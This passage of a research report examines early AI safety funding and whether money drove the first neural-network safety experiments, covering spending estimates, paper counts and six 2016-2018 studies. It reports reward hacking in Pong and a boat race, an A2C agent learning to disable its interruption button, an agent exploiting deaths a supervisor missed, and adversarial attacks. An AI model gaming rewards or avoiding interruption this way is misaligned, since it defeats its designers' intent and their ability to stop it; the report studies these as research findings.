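### Where the entries are guesses

AI Impacts describes the company estimates as very rough. Farquhar based them on conversations with some of the researchers and with people outside the companies. For Google Brain, he had only informal conversations, which suggested that about half of one person's time went to safety. He put a question mark after his estimate for OpenAI.

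The OpenAI entry for 2015, $150,000, is almost certainly too high. It equals half a year of one person's work at Farquhar's rate, but OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December, three weeks before the end of the year. If one and a half people had worked on safety for those three weeks, the cost would have been about $26,000. Using that figure instead reduces neural-network spending in 2015 from $0.70 million to $0.58 million.

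DeepMind's entry for 2016 is a bigger problem. A cost of $1.00 million implies 3.3 people working on safety all year. The post estimates that DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, but adds that most had only just arrived. Farquhar seems to have treated the year-end team as if it had been there since January.

His 2015 entry implies 1.3 people. If they had worked throughout 2016 and three more had joined for the last three months, the cost would have been

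(1.33 + 3 × 0.25) × $300,000 = $625,000

That would reduce neural-network spending in 2016 to about $1.28 million and its share of the total to 21%. The hiring dates here are hypothetical, but the correction is large compared with any amount the borderline university projects could add.

The $300,000 rate matters even more, because it affects every company entry. At $150,000 per researcher, the four programmes would have spent $0.85 million in 2016, or 15% of a smaller total. At $600,000, they would have spent $3.25 million, or 40% of a larger one.

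The company figures are also unsuitable for testing whether money held research back, because Farquhar started with the number of people and converted it into dollars. The increase from $0.70 million to $1.60 million therefore reflects his estimate that full-time equivalents grew from 2.3 to 5.3. It doesn't show how much the companies had budgeted, or whether they would have hired more people if they could have found them.

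Spending totals can also rise when researchers change employers. Farquhar gives the example of a researcher who leaves a lightly funded non-profit position for OpenAI. The researcher's estimated cost might rise tenfold while the amount of research hardly changes. Several researchers had made such moves by then, so the dollar figures probably exaggerate how much the research effort grew.

### What the 2017 forecast left out

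Farquhar called his 2017 forecast a very loose guess, and the growth it shows is partly due to what he counted. The forecast includes a $1 million placeholder for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. For 2016 he counted only $40,000 for the Center, although it had spent $920,000 in 2015. The forecast growth is 60% using his published total, but 39% if the Center is left out of both years.

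The forecast also leaves out Yoshua Bengio's centre in Montreal and FLI's next round of grants, and it could not include grants that Open Philanthropy made later in the year. If Bengio's group, Percy Liang, and Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan spent their grants evenly from the month of each award, they would have spent about $0.56 million in 2017. The Center for Human-Compatible AI could also have spent more than the $0.50 million Farquhar assumed, because its main grant came to $1.11 million a year. Together, these changes would bring neural-network spending to at most about $3.8 million, a third of the total, but only if all four groups hired people immediately and used all the money for neural networks, which is unlikely.

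OpenAI's safety spending is harder to estimate. Farquhar forecast $450,000 of safety spending there in 2017, one month before Open Philanthropy promised it $10 million a year. Counting the whole grant as safety spending would add roughly $8 million for the rest of 2017 and nearly double the field's total. But OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work, so the forecast could be far too low or about right, depending on how it divided its budget.

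Farquhar also warned that there might be a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants supporting FLI's recipients and FHI were due to end. FHI avoided one because Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million that year.

### Counting awards instead of spending

Many accounts of AI safety funding count awards rather than spending, because funders publish their awards. To see how much this changes the totals, we can replace Farquhar's spending figures for the FLI projects and the Center for Human-Compatible AI with their full awards, counted on the grant date. We can then add the 2017 grants to OpenAI, Liang, the Montreal institute, and Levine and Dragan in the same way. We leave the figures for MIRI and FHI unchanged, because their grants paid for part of budgets that Farquhar had already counted.

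| Year | Spending ($m) | Awards in full on the grant date ($m) | The same without OpenAI's grant ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 9.85 | 9.85 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 9.78 | 9.78 |
| 2017 | 10.06 | 42.77 | 12.77 |

Spending rose fairly steadily, while the amount awarded each year rose more than fivefold in 2015, stayed flat in 2016 and then quadrupled in 2017. The 2017 increase came almost entirely from one grant. A reader who looked only at the 2015 jump in awards might conclude that there was plenty of money for experiments by early 2016, although most of the recipients had barely begun to spend it. The 2017 jump might instead lead a reader to conclude that the money came after the first experiments.

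The date of an award can be unclear. Open Philanthropy decided late in FLI's selection process to contribute, and finalised its own grant well after the selection ended.

Open Philanthropy's awards show the largest gap between promises and spending. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants in the field up to mid-2026, puts Open Philanthropy's awards for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2016 figure happens to match Farquhar's total for the whole field, but it measures one funder's promises. The dataset is also a secondary source and should be used with some care. It lists the first grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI as lasting two years, while Open Philanthropy lists five. The shorter period would raise the grant's annual value from $1.1 million to $2.8 million.

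About 85% of the money Open Philanthropy awarded over those three years was for grants it made in 2017. By the end of 2016, recipients could have spent roughly $0.7 million of its money:

- about $0.44 million through FLI, on Farquhar's payout schedule
- about $0.21 million at MIRI, if it spent its one-year grant evenly from August
- about $0.05 million at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

That is about 15% of the increase in the field's spending since 2014. The field had therefore almost quadrupled its spending before most of Open Philanthropy's money could have had any direct effect. People might have started projects earlier because they expected future grants, but those grants could not have paid their salaries before the money arrived.

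### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The field has since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion over the year, having committed $352 million in August.

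The broadest recent estimate comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), by the funding platform Manifund. The 13 funders in its main table together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of the money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture.

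Manifund's scope is broader than Farquhar's in some respects. Its 2025 total of $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines two funds, one of which covers other global catastrophic risks as well as AI. The 2026 total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers protection against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had published no list of these grants by 1 November 2026. Without them, the total would be $1.60 billion.

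Manifund's table is narrower in other respects. It leaves out companies' spending on their own safety research, which made up about a quarter of Farquhar's total for 2016. It also has no entries for government funders, although *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $159 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Subtracting the $1.60 million that companies spent from the $9.78 million in the award-based column gives a closer comparison with 2016. Before adjusting for inflation, grants in 2025 were about 70 times the remaining $8.2 million, and the expected total for 2026 is more than 220 times that amount.

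These are mostly commitments, and some will take years to spend. Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Spread evenly, that is more than $35 million a year for Redwood and almost $23 million a year for Epoch. Epoch's yearly amount alone is more than three times what the whole field spent in 2016.

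## Did the number of safety papers using neural networks rise after 2015?

The number probably rose, and the rise probably began in 2017. None of the 67 works in one list from 2016 is clearly a neural-network safety experiment, while at least 12 of the 142 works in the matching list from 2018 are. There is better evidence that safety research of all kinds increased, but the larger counts mix experiments with theory and do not reliably cover the years before 2016.

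### A database that starts in 2016

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, tried to collect all the formal research on the safety of transformative AI that 17 organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. The organisations include MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They found about 360 items, including journal articles, conference papers, preprints and reports. The database also holds about 570 others that are older, less formal or from elsewhere, but its coverage of those is patchy.

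Riedel and Deibel count a work if concern about transformative AI motivated it and it contains substantive material on making such AI safe. They leave out any paper that its authors would probably have written without that concern. This should exclude most research that was merely relabelled as safety work, but it requires guessing what researchers would otherwise have done.

They divide the works into technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers subjects like forecasting and governance. They give exact yearly numbers of technical safety works only for 2019 and 2020.

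| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal works from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal works from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in formal works. The pandemic may have contributed, and they had probably not yet found many papers from 2020. Formal works from other organisations rose from 19 to 32 (the second row minus the first), so some of the research may have moved there.

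The five-year total gives a rough idea of the earlier years. The 17 organisations produced 123 technical works in 2019 and 2020 together, which leaves

technical works per year, 2016–2018 = (360 × technical share − 123) ÷ 3

| Assumed technical share of the 360 items | Technical works per year, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 |
| 67% | 39 |
| 75% | 49 |
| 85% | 61 |

The average for 2019 and 2020 was 61.5 a year. Output in the earlier years could have matched that only if about 85% of the items were technical. That is unlikely, because several of the organisations, including AI Impacts and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, work mainly on strategy or policy. Technical safety research therefore probably grew between the two periods, though this calculation cannot show in which year.

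The database also cannot show what changed in 2015. Riedel and Deibel left works from 2015 and earlier out of their analysis because organisations often had incomplete records of them.

### How the counting rules affect the trend

The database links a paper to an organisation if an author lists the organisation as an affiliation or acknowledges its funding. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is one of the 17 organisations, so a professor's paper could enter the main count because FLI funded it, while a similar paper without the grant would not. Papers must still pass the test of motivation, but the count will tend to rise with funding even if researchers do the same work as before, which makes it a poor test of the budget explanation.

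Jacob Steinhardt raised a related problem in a comment on the database. The database included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference, according to Steinhardt, was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He also pointed out that the database covered DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness fairly thoroughly but left out very similar work from universities.

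Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline, and that he would now drop most of the DeepMind papers on the same subjects too, because researchers would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed. He thought similar papers would have appeared within about three years, but that a paper should not have to be irreplaceable to count. This dispute affects the experimental papers far more than the theoretical ones, because adversarial robustness research usually involves neural networks.

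MIRI's secrecy from 2018 onward also distorts the trend. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI works from 2020 in the database are papers that first appeared as preprints several years earlier. A count of published papers therefore understates theoretical work in the later years and overstates the share of experiments.

Publication dates add a smaller error. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint from its first appearance, but switch to the publication date if a journal or conference later publishes it. MIRI's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017, but they count it as a 2020 paper. This could make growth seem to start later than it did.

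Even with perfect dates, the technical category would not separate experiments from theory, because it includes both decision theory and robustness. Jan Kirchner and colleagues came closer to separating them in a data-driven survey of the alignment literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the five clusters they found. One is empirical work on systems, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that act in a real or simulated environment. Another is foundational work, including MIRI's agent foundations research. A third, "tool alignment", covers systems that do not act as agents, such as classifiers and language models.

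The clusters show that by the early 2020s experimental research was a recognisable part of the field alongside theory. But they are an imperfect measure of neural-network experiments, because the empirical cluster includes assistance games, which researchers can study mathematically. In these games, a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer. *Ten Hard Problems* also gives no yearly totals for the clusters.

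### Sorting the works from 2016 and 2018

*Timeline of AI safety* gives 2016 as the first year of an annual literature review that compares AI safety organisations for donors. The review's reference lists cover theory, experiments, strategy and policy, so they can serve as a sample. Riedel and Deibel used the reviews as one of their sources, so this sample is not fully independent of their work.

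The sorting here applies the following rule to each entry, mostly on the basis of its title and the review's description:

- It counts if the researchers trained, tested or attacked a neural network to study reliability, human control or how a system learns what people want.
- Research agendas, surveys of the literature and announcements of competitions do not count.
- A study of neural networks with no clear safety question does not count.
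- Entries that may have involved neural networks but give no clear sign of it are counted separately as doubtful.

This rule applies whether or not the researchers wanted to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, so it is broader than the definition used elsewhere in this report. The third row of the table includes only works from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where that aim is easier to assume.

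| | 2016 list | 2018 list |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 67 | 142 |
| Clear neural-network safety experiments | 0 | 12 |
| Of these, from OpenAI, DeepMind or the Center for Human-Compatible AI | 0 | 6 |
| Share of all entries that are clear cases | 0% | 8% |
| Clear and doubtful cases together | 1 | 16 |

The six in the narrower count are:

- Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei's study of training a system on hard tasks by splitting them into easier ones
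- Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei's work on debate between AI systems
- Borja Ibarz and colleagues' study of learning Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations
- Jan Leike and colleagues' simple test environments for safety problems
- Aaron Tucker, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell's work on inferring goals in video games
- Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine's study of a system that shares control with a person

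The other six are about adversarial attacks, formal guarantees for networks, and networks that can detect when they are likely to be wrong. Riedel and Steinhardt disagreed about papers of this kind. The narrower count fits Riedel's view, and the broader one fits Steinhardt's.

The 2016 list is mostly mathematics, strategy and conventional AI methods. It includes MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's theory of systems that people can safely interrupt, and several of the papers that FLI had funded. The doubtful case is a paper by Steinhardt and Percy Liang on estimating a model's error without labelled data, because they may have tested their method on a neural network. The four doubtful papers from 2018, on image segmentation, collision avoidance, imitation learning and reconstructing a model from its explanations, probably all used neural networks.

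The 2018 review included organisations that the 2016 review had left out, and its author had read more widely. The 2016 review has only a couple of sentences on OpenAI and no section on DeepMind, although companies accounted for almost all of the money spent on neural-network safety research that year. Better coverage of companies could therefore explain some of the apparent rise.

But better coverage of 2016 would probably not have added many experiments. By the end of that year, OpenAI had existed for only a year and the Center for Human-Compatible AI for about four months. DeepMind is the more serious omission, but most of the three or four people working on safety there had only just joined. The 2016 figure should perhaps be one or two instead of zero, but is unlikely to be close to 12.

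### Was the rise faster than that of machine learning?

Machine learning as a whole was growing quickly in these years. If safety experiments had only kept pace with it, safety funding would not be needed to explain their growth. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest in the field, accepted about 570 papers in 2016 and about 1,010 in 2018, a rise of 77%. This is only a rough measure of the field's growth, because the number of papers a conference accepts also depends on its policies.

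The number of entries in the annual review rose by 112% over the same period. Some of the increase came from wider reading for the review, so it is only weak evidence that safety research grew faster than machine learning.

Neural-network experiments are a better test because there were none in the first list. If their number had grown only as fast as the conference, the 12 from 2018 would imply about seven in 2016. The chance of finding none can be estimated with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen in a fixed period:

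chance of finding none = e^(−expected number)

| 2018 count | Assumed growth since 2016 | Expected in 2016 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 77%, like the conference | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 112%, like the review's list | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 77%, like the conference | 3.4 | 3% |
| 6 | 112%, like the review's list | 2.8 | 6% |

These percentages are too low. Papers are not independent, since the same team often writes several, and the 2016 review could have missed some company papers. Neural networks were also becoming the dominant method in machine learning, so research on them probably grew faster than the conference did. If that research had quadrupled in two years, the chance of finding none in 2016 would be 5% with the broader count and 22% with the narrower one.

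Safety experiments therefore probably grew faster than machine learning in general, and less certainly faster than other research on neural networks. If safety researchers adopted neural networks only at the same rate as everyone else in AI, the new methods could explain much of the rise without any change in safety funding.

In 2020, however, the same conference accepted about a third more papers than in 2019, while Riedel and Deibel's count of formal technical works from all organisations fell by 11%. Even if they missed some papers from 2020, their figures are no evidence that safety research was still growing faster than machine learning.

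### When the rise began

The first list covers roughly December 2015 to November 2016 and contains no clear experiments. The second contains 12. According to the review, 11 of these date from 2018 and one, the test environments by Leike and colleagues, from November 2017. Other experiments had appeared earlier in 2017. For example, William Saunders and colleagues at FHI used Atari games to test whether human oversight could stop a system from making disastrous mistakes while it learned. The rise therefore most likely began in 2017.

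The rise could have begun in late 2016. *Timeline of AI safety* describes OpenAI's safety work as accelerating that year, and the 2016 review would have missed anything that came out in the last few weeks of the year. A start in 2018 fits less well with the experiments from 2017. The date is probably right to within a year.

The rise would start earlier only under a much broader definition of safety research, one that counted all papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool a classifier. Researchers described these inputs in 2013, and papers on them multiplied over the next few years. Under that definition, the rise would start in 2013 or 2014, before FLI or Open Philanthropy had made any grants for AI safety. Riedel and Deibel reject most of these papers because they think other concerns motivated the work, such as making AI systems more capable or addressing near-term risks.

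## Who paid for the first safety experiments on neural networks?

Companies and philanthropists each paid for some of the first safety experiments on neural networks. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran two of the main studies of 2017 as part of their jobs. Grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Open Philanthropy supported experiments at Oxford and Stanford, and FLI had also supported Paul Christiano before he worked on one of the company studies. The researchers mention only one source of government money, a student's fellowship.

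### The funders of six early papers

The first paper is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which is listed because all three of the 2017 papers below cite it. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained networks on people's choices between short video clips. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human supervision by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, appeared the next month, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, followed in November.

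The other two papers come from Percy Liang's group at Stanford and are about defences against adversarial attacks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, came out in January 2018, and *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* came out that November.

| Paper | Date | Authors' employers or universities | Outside funders named | Kind of money |
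|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (agenda) | June 2016 | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | FLI, for Christiano | Company and philanthropic |
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | None | Company |
| Saunders and colleagues | July 2017 | Oxford, Stanford | FLI, Future of Humanity Institute | Philanthropic |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2017 | DeepMind, Australian National University | None | Company |
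| Raghunathan and colleagues | January 2018 | Stanford | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | November 2018 | Stanford | FLI, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation, National Science Foundation | Philanthropic and government |

The labels in the last column are approximate. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a European Research Council grant as well as private donations, so some public money may have reached the Oxford study. The universities also paid part of their professors' salaries. Acknowledgements don't give amounts, so a fellowship for one student looks the same as a grant that paid for most of a project.

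FLI supported three of the six papers, which is a lot for a programme whose typical grant was about $60,000 a year. None of the three awards had looked like a neural-network project in 2015. Christiano and Owain Evans had proposed work on learning human values, and Liang had proposed methods for machine learning in general. Sorting FLI's awards by their abstracts therefore understates how much of the money eventually reached neural networks. Adding all of Evans's $227,212 award to the three projects that mentioned networks would raise the neural-network share of the round from 3.6% to 7.0%.

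Three other lines of early research had similar backing, judging by where the researchers worked. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2017 that a robot should treat its stated reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, and Leike and colleagues call the results on toy problems promising. Open Philanthropy probably helped fund this work, since it had paid for the launch of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. FLI had funded Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Google presumably paid for Chris Olah's research on what the parts of a network respond to, since he did it while working at Google Brain.

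### Teaching a network from human choices

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a system for tasks where people recognise good behaviour but can't write a reward function for it. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. One network controls a simulated robot or plays a game, and learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
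3. Other networks learn from these choices to predict how much reward each moment deserves.

The reward networks assume that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and more reliably so when the gap is large:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

A and B are the predicted total rewards of the two clips. If A is 2 and B is 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks clip A. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 71%.

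On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave nearly the same performance as ordinary training with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, where the system learned something on most of them with 5,500 comparisons. On the driving game Enduro it did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true score, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. People also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The results with human feedback are less certain than those with simulated feedback, because each human test was run only once and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks and for the backflips.

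The study also produced a clear example of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

The computing and labelling for the experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing, and that five hours of labelling at the American minimum wage cost about $36. At those rates, the seven Atari runs with human feedback would have cost $427. A thousand runs without human labels would have cost about $25,000, as much as a company researcher for one month at AI Impacts' estimate of $300,000 a year. Salaries were therefore almost certainly the main expense. A small institute could have paid for the computing, but it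 would also have needed people who could make the method work, and the learning algorithms the team used dated only from 2015 and 2016.

### Testing agents in small worlds

Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind built their test environments as gridworlds, which resemble chessboards of at most ten squares by ten. A simulated agent moves one square at a time and earns a reward that it can observe. A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, measures whether it did what the designers wanted. The team chose problems with very powerful future systems in mind, so the study clearly counts as AI safety research.

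In one environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a 2026 paper that reuses five of the environments, reports the resulting scores, which show why an agent might cause damage on its way to the goal.

| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden performance score |
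|---|---|---|
| Push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck | 45 | 35 |
| Take a detour and push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

An agent that only wants reward will take the short route for 2 extra points, although its performance score is then 8 points lower.

Another environment tests whether an agent will let people switch it off. On its way to the goal, the agent crosses a square that stops it half the time. By *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an uninterrupted agent earns 42, while one that first presses a button to disable the interruption earns 38. An interrupted agent loses a point for every step of the 100-step episode, so ignoring the button earns on average

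(42 − 100) ÷ 2 = −29

Pressing the button is therefore much more rewarding, although the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

The team trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They used 20 runs for each and discarded the worst quarter. In four environments, both algorithms earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. For example, in a boat race they went back and forth over one square instead of completing the course. A2C learned to press the button that disables interruption. Rainbow did not, as Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI had predicted in a 2016 theoretical paper.

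Both algorithms also performed badly when their environment changed. They had learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one square, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, and in some runs the agent went straight into the lava.

Leike and colleagues admit that many of these failures were to be expected, because nobody had designed the algorithms to handle the problems and the agents couldn't see the score the researchers judged them by. The results are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous deep learning is. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused the environments, presenting them as text to language models without describing the goals or the safety properties.

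The networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units each, so the project needed little computing power. But it did need skill, because the team had to do a good deal of tuning before the algorithms even earned high rewards. A theory institute with money for hardware but nobody experienced in deep reinforcement learning would probably have found the work difficult.

### The Oxford study of human intervention

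Evans is the only author of *Trial without Error* who led one of FLI's 2015 projects, so the FLI grant named in the paper is almost certainly his. Saunders and colleagues asked whether a system could learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic mistake. They tested this on three Atari games and chose what counted as a catastrophe in each. In Pong, for example, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level.

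One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A second neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, while an unsupervised agent caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker only reduced deaths, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to get extra points by dying at the top of the screen and the Blocker didn't recognise it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, then retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death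 rate by a factor of 20.

They also trained an agent with penalties but no blocking. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the network gradually lost what it had learned about how bad catastrophes were, and relearned it only by causing another.

The main weakness of the scheme is the human time it takes:

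human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the supervisor needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. If an agent already avoided most catastrophes, one might occur only once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to more complicated environments. Other researchers have kept working on human intervention, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites the study.

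The study is some of the best evidence that modest grants could produce neural-network experiments. It appeared about two years after FLI announced its awards, which is roughly the delay we would expect if a lack of money had held the work back. FHI, one of the two original institutes, also funded it. But Evans had not mentioned neural networks in his abstract for FLI. The award was the same size in 2017 as in 2015, so the work did not turn to deep learning because of a bigger grant. New collaborators, new tools or a change of mind are more likely reasons.

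The team used mostly free tools, including OpenAI's collection of test environments and its open-source versions of the learning algorithms. OpenAI had lowered the cost of an experiment that philanthropists paid for. Researchers in 2012 would have had to write much of this software themselves.

### Stanford's guarantees against attack

Liang received grants from both FLI and Open Philanthropy. In research on adversarial attacks, researchers kept proposing defences that others then defeated with stronger attacks, and his group worked on this problem. A certificate would end this cycle for a given kind of attack by proving that no such attack can push a network's error above a certain level.

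Calculating the worst possible attack exactly takes far too long for most networks. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem, in which the attacker can use every real attack and some impossible ones. The worst result in this larger set is at least as bad as the worst real attack, so it gives an upper limit on the error. This method, called semidefinite relaxation, is not useful if the set is too large, because the limit may then be close to 100%.

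They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and allowed the attacker to change the brightness of each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. The network misclassified 4.2% of ordinary images. Their certificate showed that no such attack could raise the error above 35%, and the strongest attack they tried reached about 16%.

Later in 2018 the group developed a tighter method that also worked for deeper networks. The table shows its results for 1,000 test images. The true worst-case error lies between the error under a real attack and the lowest of the guaranteed limits.

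| Network | Error under a real attack | Limit from the new method | Limit from linear programming | Limit from the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's earlier two-layer network | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Two-layer network trained for linear programming | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Four-layer network trained against attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

For the earlier network, the new method narrowed the range of possible errors from 20 percentage points to 5, but it was slow. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* reports an average of 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, so checking 1,000 images one after another would take about 17 days for each network. That is inconvenient but affordable for a university. Standard software could not handle the large convolutional networks that do better on images, and real attackers may make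 changes that don't fit the mathematical definition.

Whether this was AI safety research in the narrow sense is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues mention security, self-driving cars and critical infrastructure, but not severe harm from advanced AI, so a strict count would leave the work out. Liang may still have intended his group's work to help with catastrophic risks, since he had told Open Philanthropy that the general principles might do so.

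Similar research would also have happened without the grants. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed certificates based on linear programming at about the same time. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with a guaranteed error of at most 5.7%, compared with 35% for the Stanford group's smaller network.

The dates also suggest that Open Philanthropy did not start this project. Its main grant to Liang ran from July 2017, and his group released a first version of the January 2018 paper before Kolter and Wong's appeared that November, so the research probably began before the grant. The FLI award is a more plausible source of early support, and Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered more for the later paper.

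### The company teams

The company safety teams were very small at the end of 2016. The table combines Sebastian Farquhar's estimates for AI Impacts with author counts from the company papers. Those counts include people who spent only part of their time on safety.

| Company | First year with an estimate | Estimated full-time equivalents in 2016 | Authors on the papers above | Main source of money |
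|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2015 | 3 to 4 at the end of the year | 8 | Google's parent company, Alphabet |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 1.5 | 4 | Donations |
| Google Brain | 2015 | 0.5 | 3 | Google |

Amodei is in both the Google Brain and OpenAI rows because he had moved to OpenAI by June 2017, and Christiano is in the OpenAI row because he worked there by 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had three Google Brain authors, Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané. Three people writing an agenda could be consistent with Farquhar's estimate of half a person, since they had other work, but it shows how uncertain such estimates are. Amodei's departure must have been a considerable loss for so small a group.

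Farquhar's forecast of $1.5 million for DeepMind in 2017 is equivalent to five full-time researchers. That looks reasonable, because eight people wrote the gridworlds paper that November, and one of them, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had many other duties.

OpenAI's money is harder to classify because OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017. When it announced its founding in December 2015, it said Elon Musk and other backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. If donations to OpenAI count as philanthropy, then the study of human preferences had mixed funding, and the gridworlds are the only experiment here that a company paid for alone. But the donors were mainly supporting AI research in general, and Christiano and his colleagues worked there as they would have at a company.

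Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have made the preferences study possible. It promised OpenAI $10 million a year in March 2017, three months before the paper came out, and most of the work must have been well advanced by then.

Several of the researchers had links to the organisations that had started the field. Jan Leike had been at FHI before he joined DeepMind, and Victoria Krakovna had co-founded FLI. No MIRI employee co-wrote any of the six papers, although Max Harms and others at MIRI helped DeepMind develop one of the gridworlds.

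Some of the DeepMind authors had earlier done theoretical work. Orseau published mathematical papers in 2011 on agents that can modify themselves, and Leike and Tom Everitt worked together on decision theory in 2015. They took up experiments once a company employed them, which partly supports the budget explanation. However, networks as small as DeepMind's would not have been expensive to train at a university. The company probably helped more by giving them colleagues who knew deep reinforcement learning, and time to work with them, than by giving them computers they could not otherwise have used.

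### How philanthropy helped indirectly

Philanthropy's clearest indirect contribution was to support researchers before companies hired them. An FLI grant supported Christiano at Berkeley while he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although he did a smaller part of the work as a contractor, including at OpenAI. A year later he was at OpenAI and the first author of the preferences study. The grant let him spend time on the agenda, but it is hard to tell whether it changed his career. He was already writing about controlling AI systems in 2015, and OpenAI might well have hired him without the grant.

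The institutes also supplied ideas. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, suggested the gridworld in which an agent puts a bucket over its head so that all its tomato plants look watered. Harms and his MIRI colleagues worked on the gridworld that tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues cite Armstrong's work for that problem and his paper with Orseau for safe interruption. Donor-funded theoretical research therefore contributed to at least three of DeepMind's environments. This is good evidence that the early work was useful to experimenters, though it doesn't show that the institutes had wanted to run the experiments themselves.

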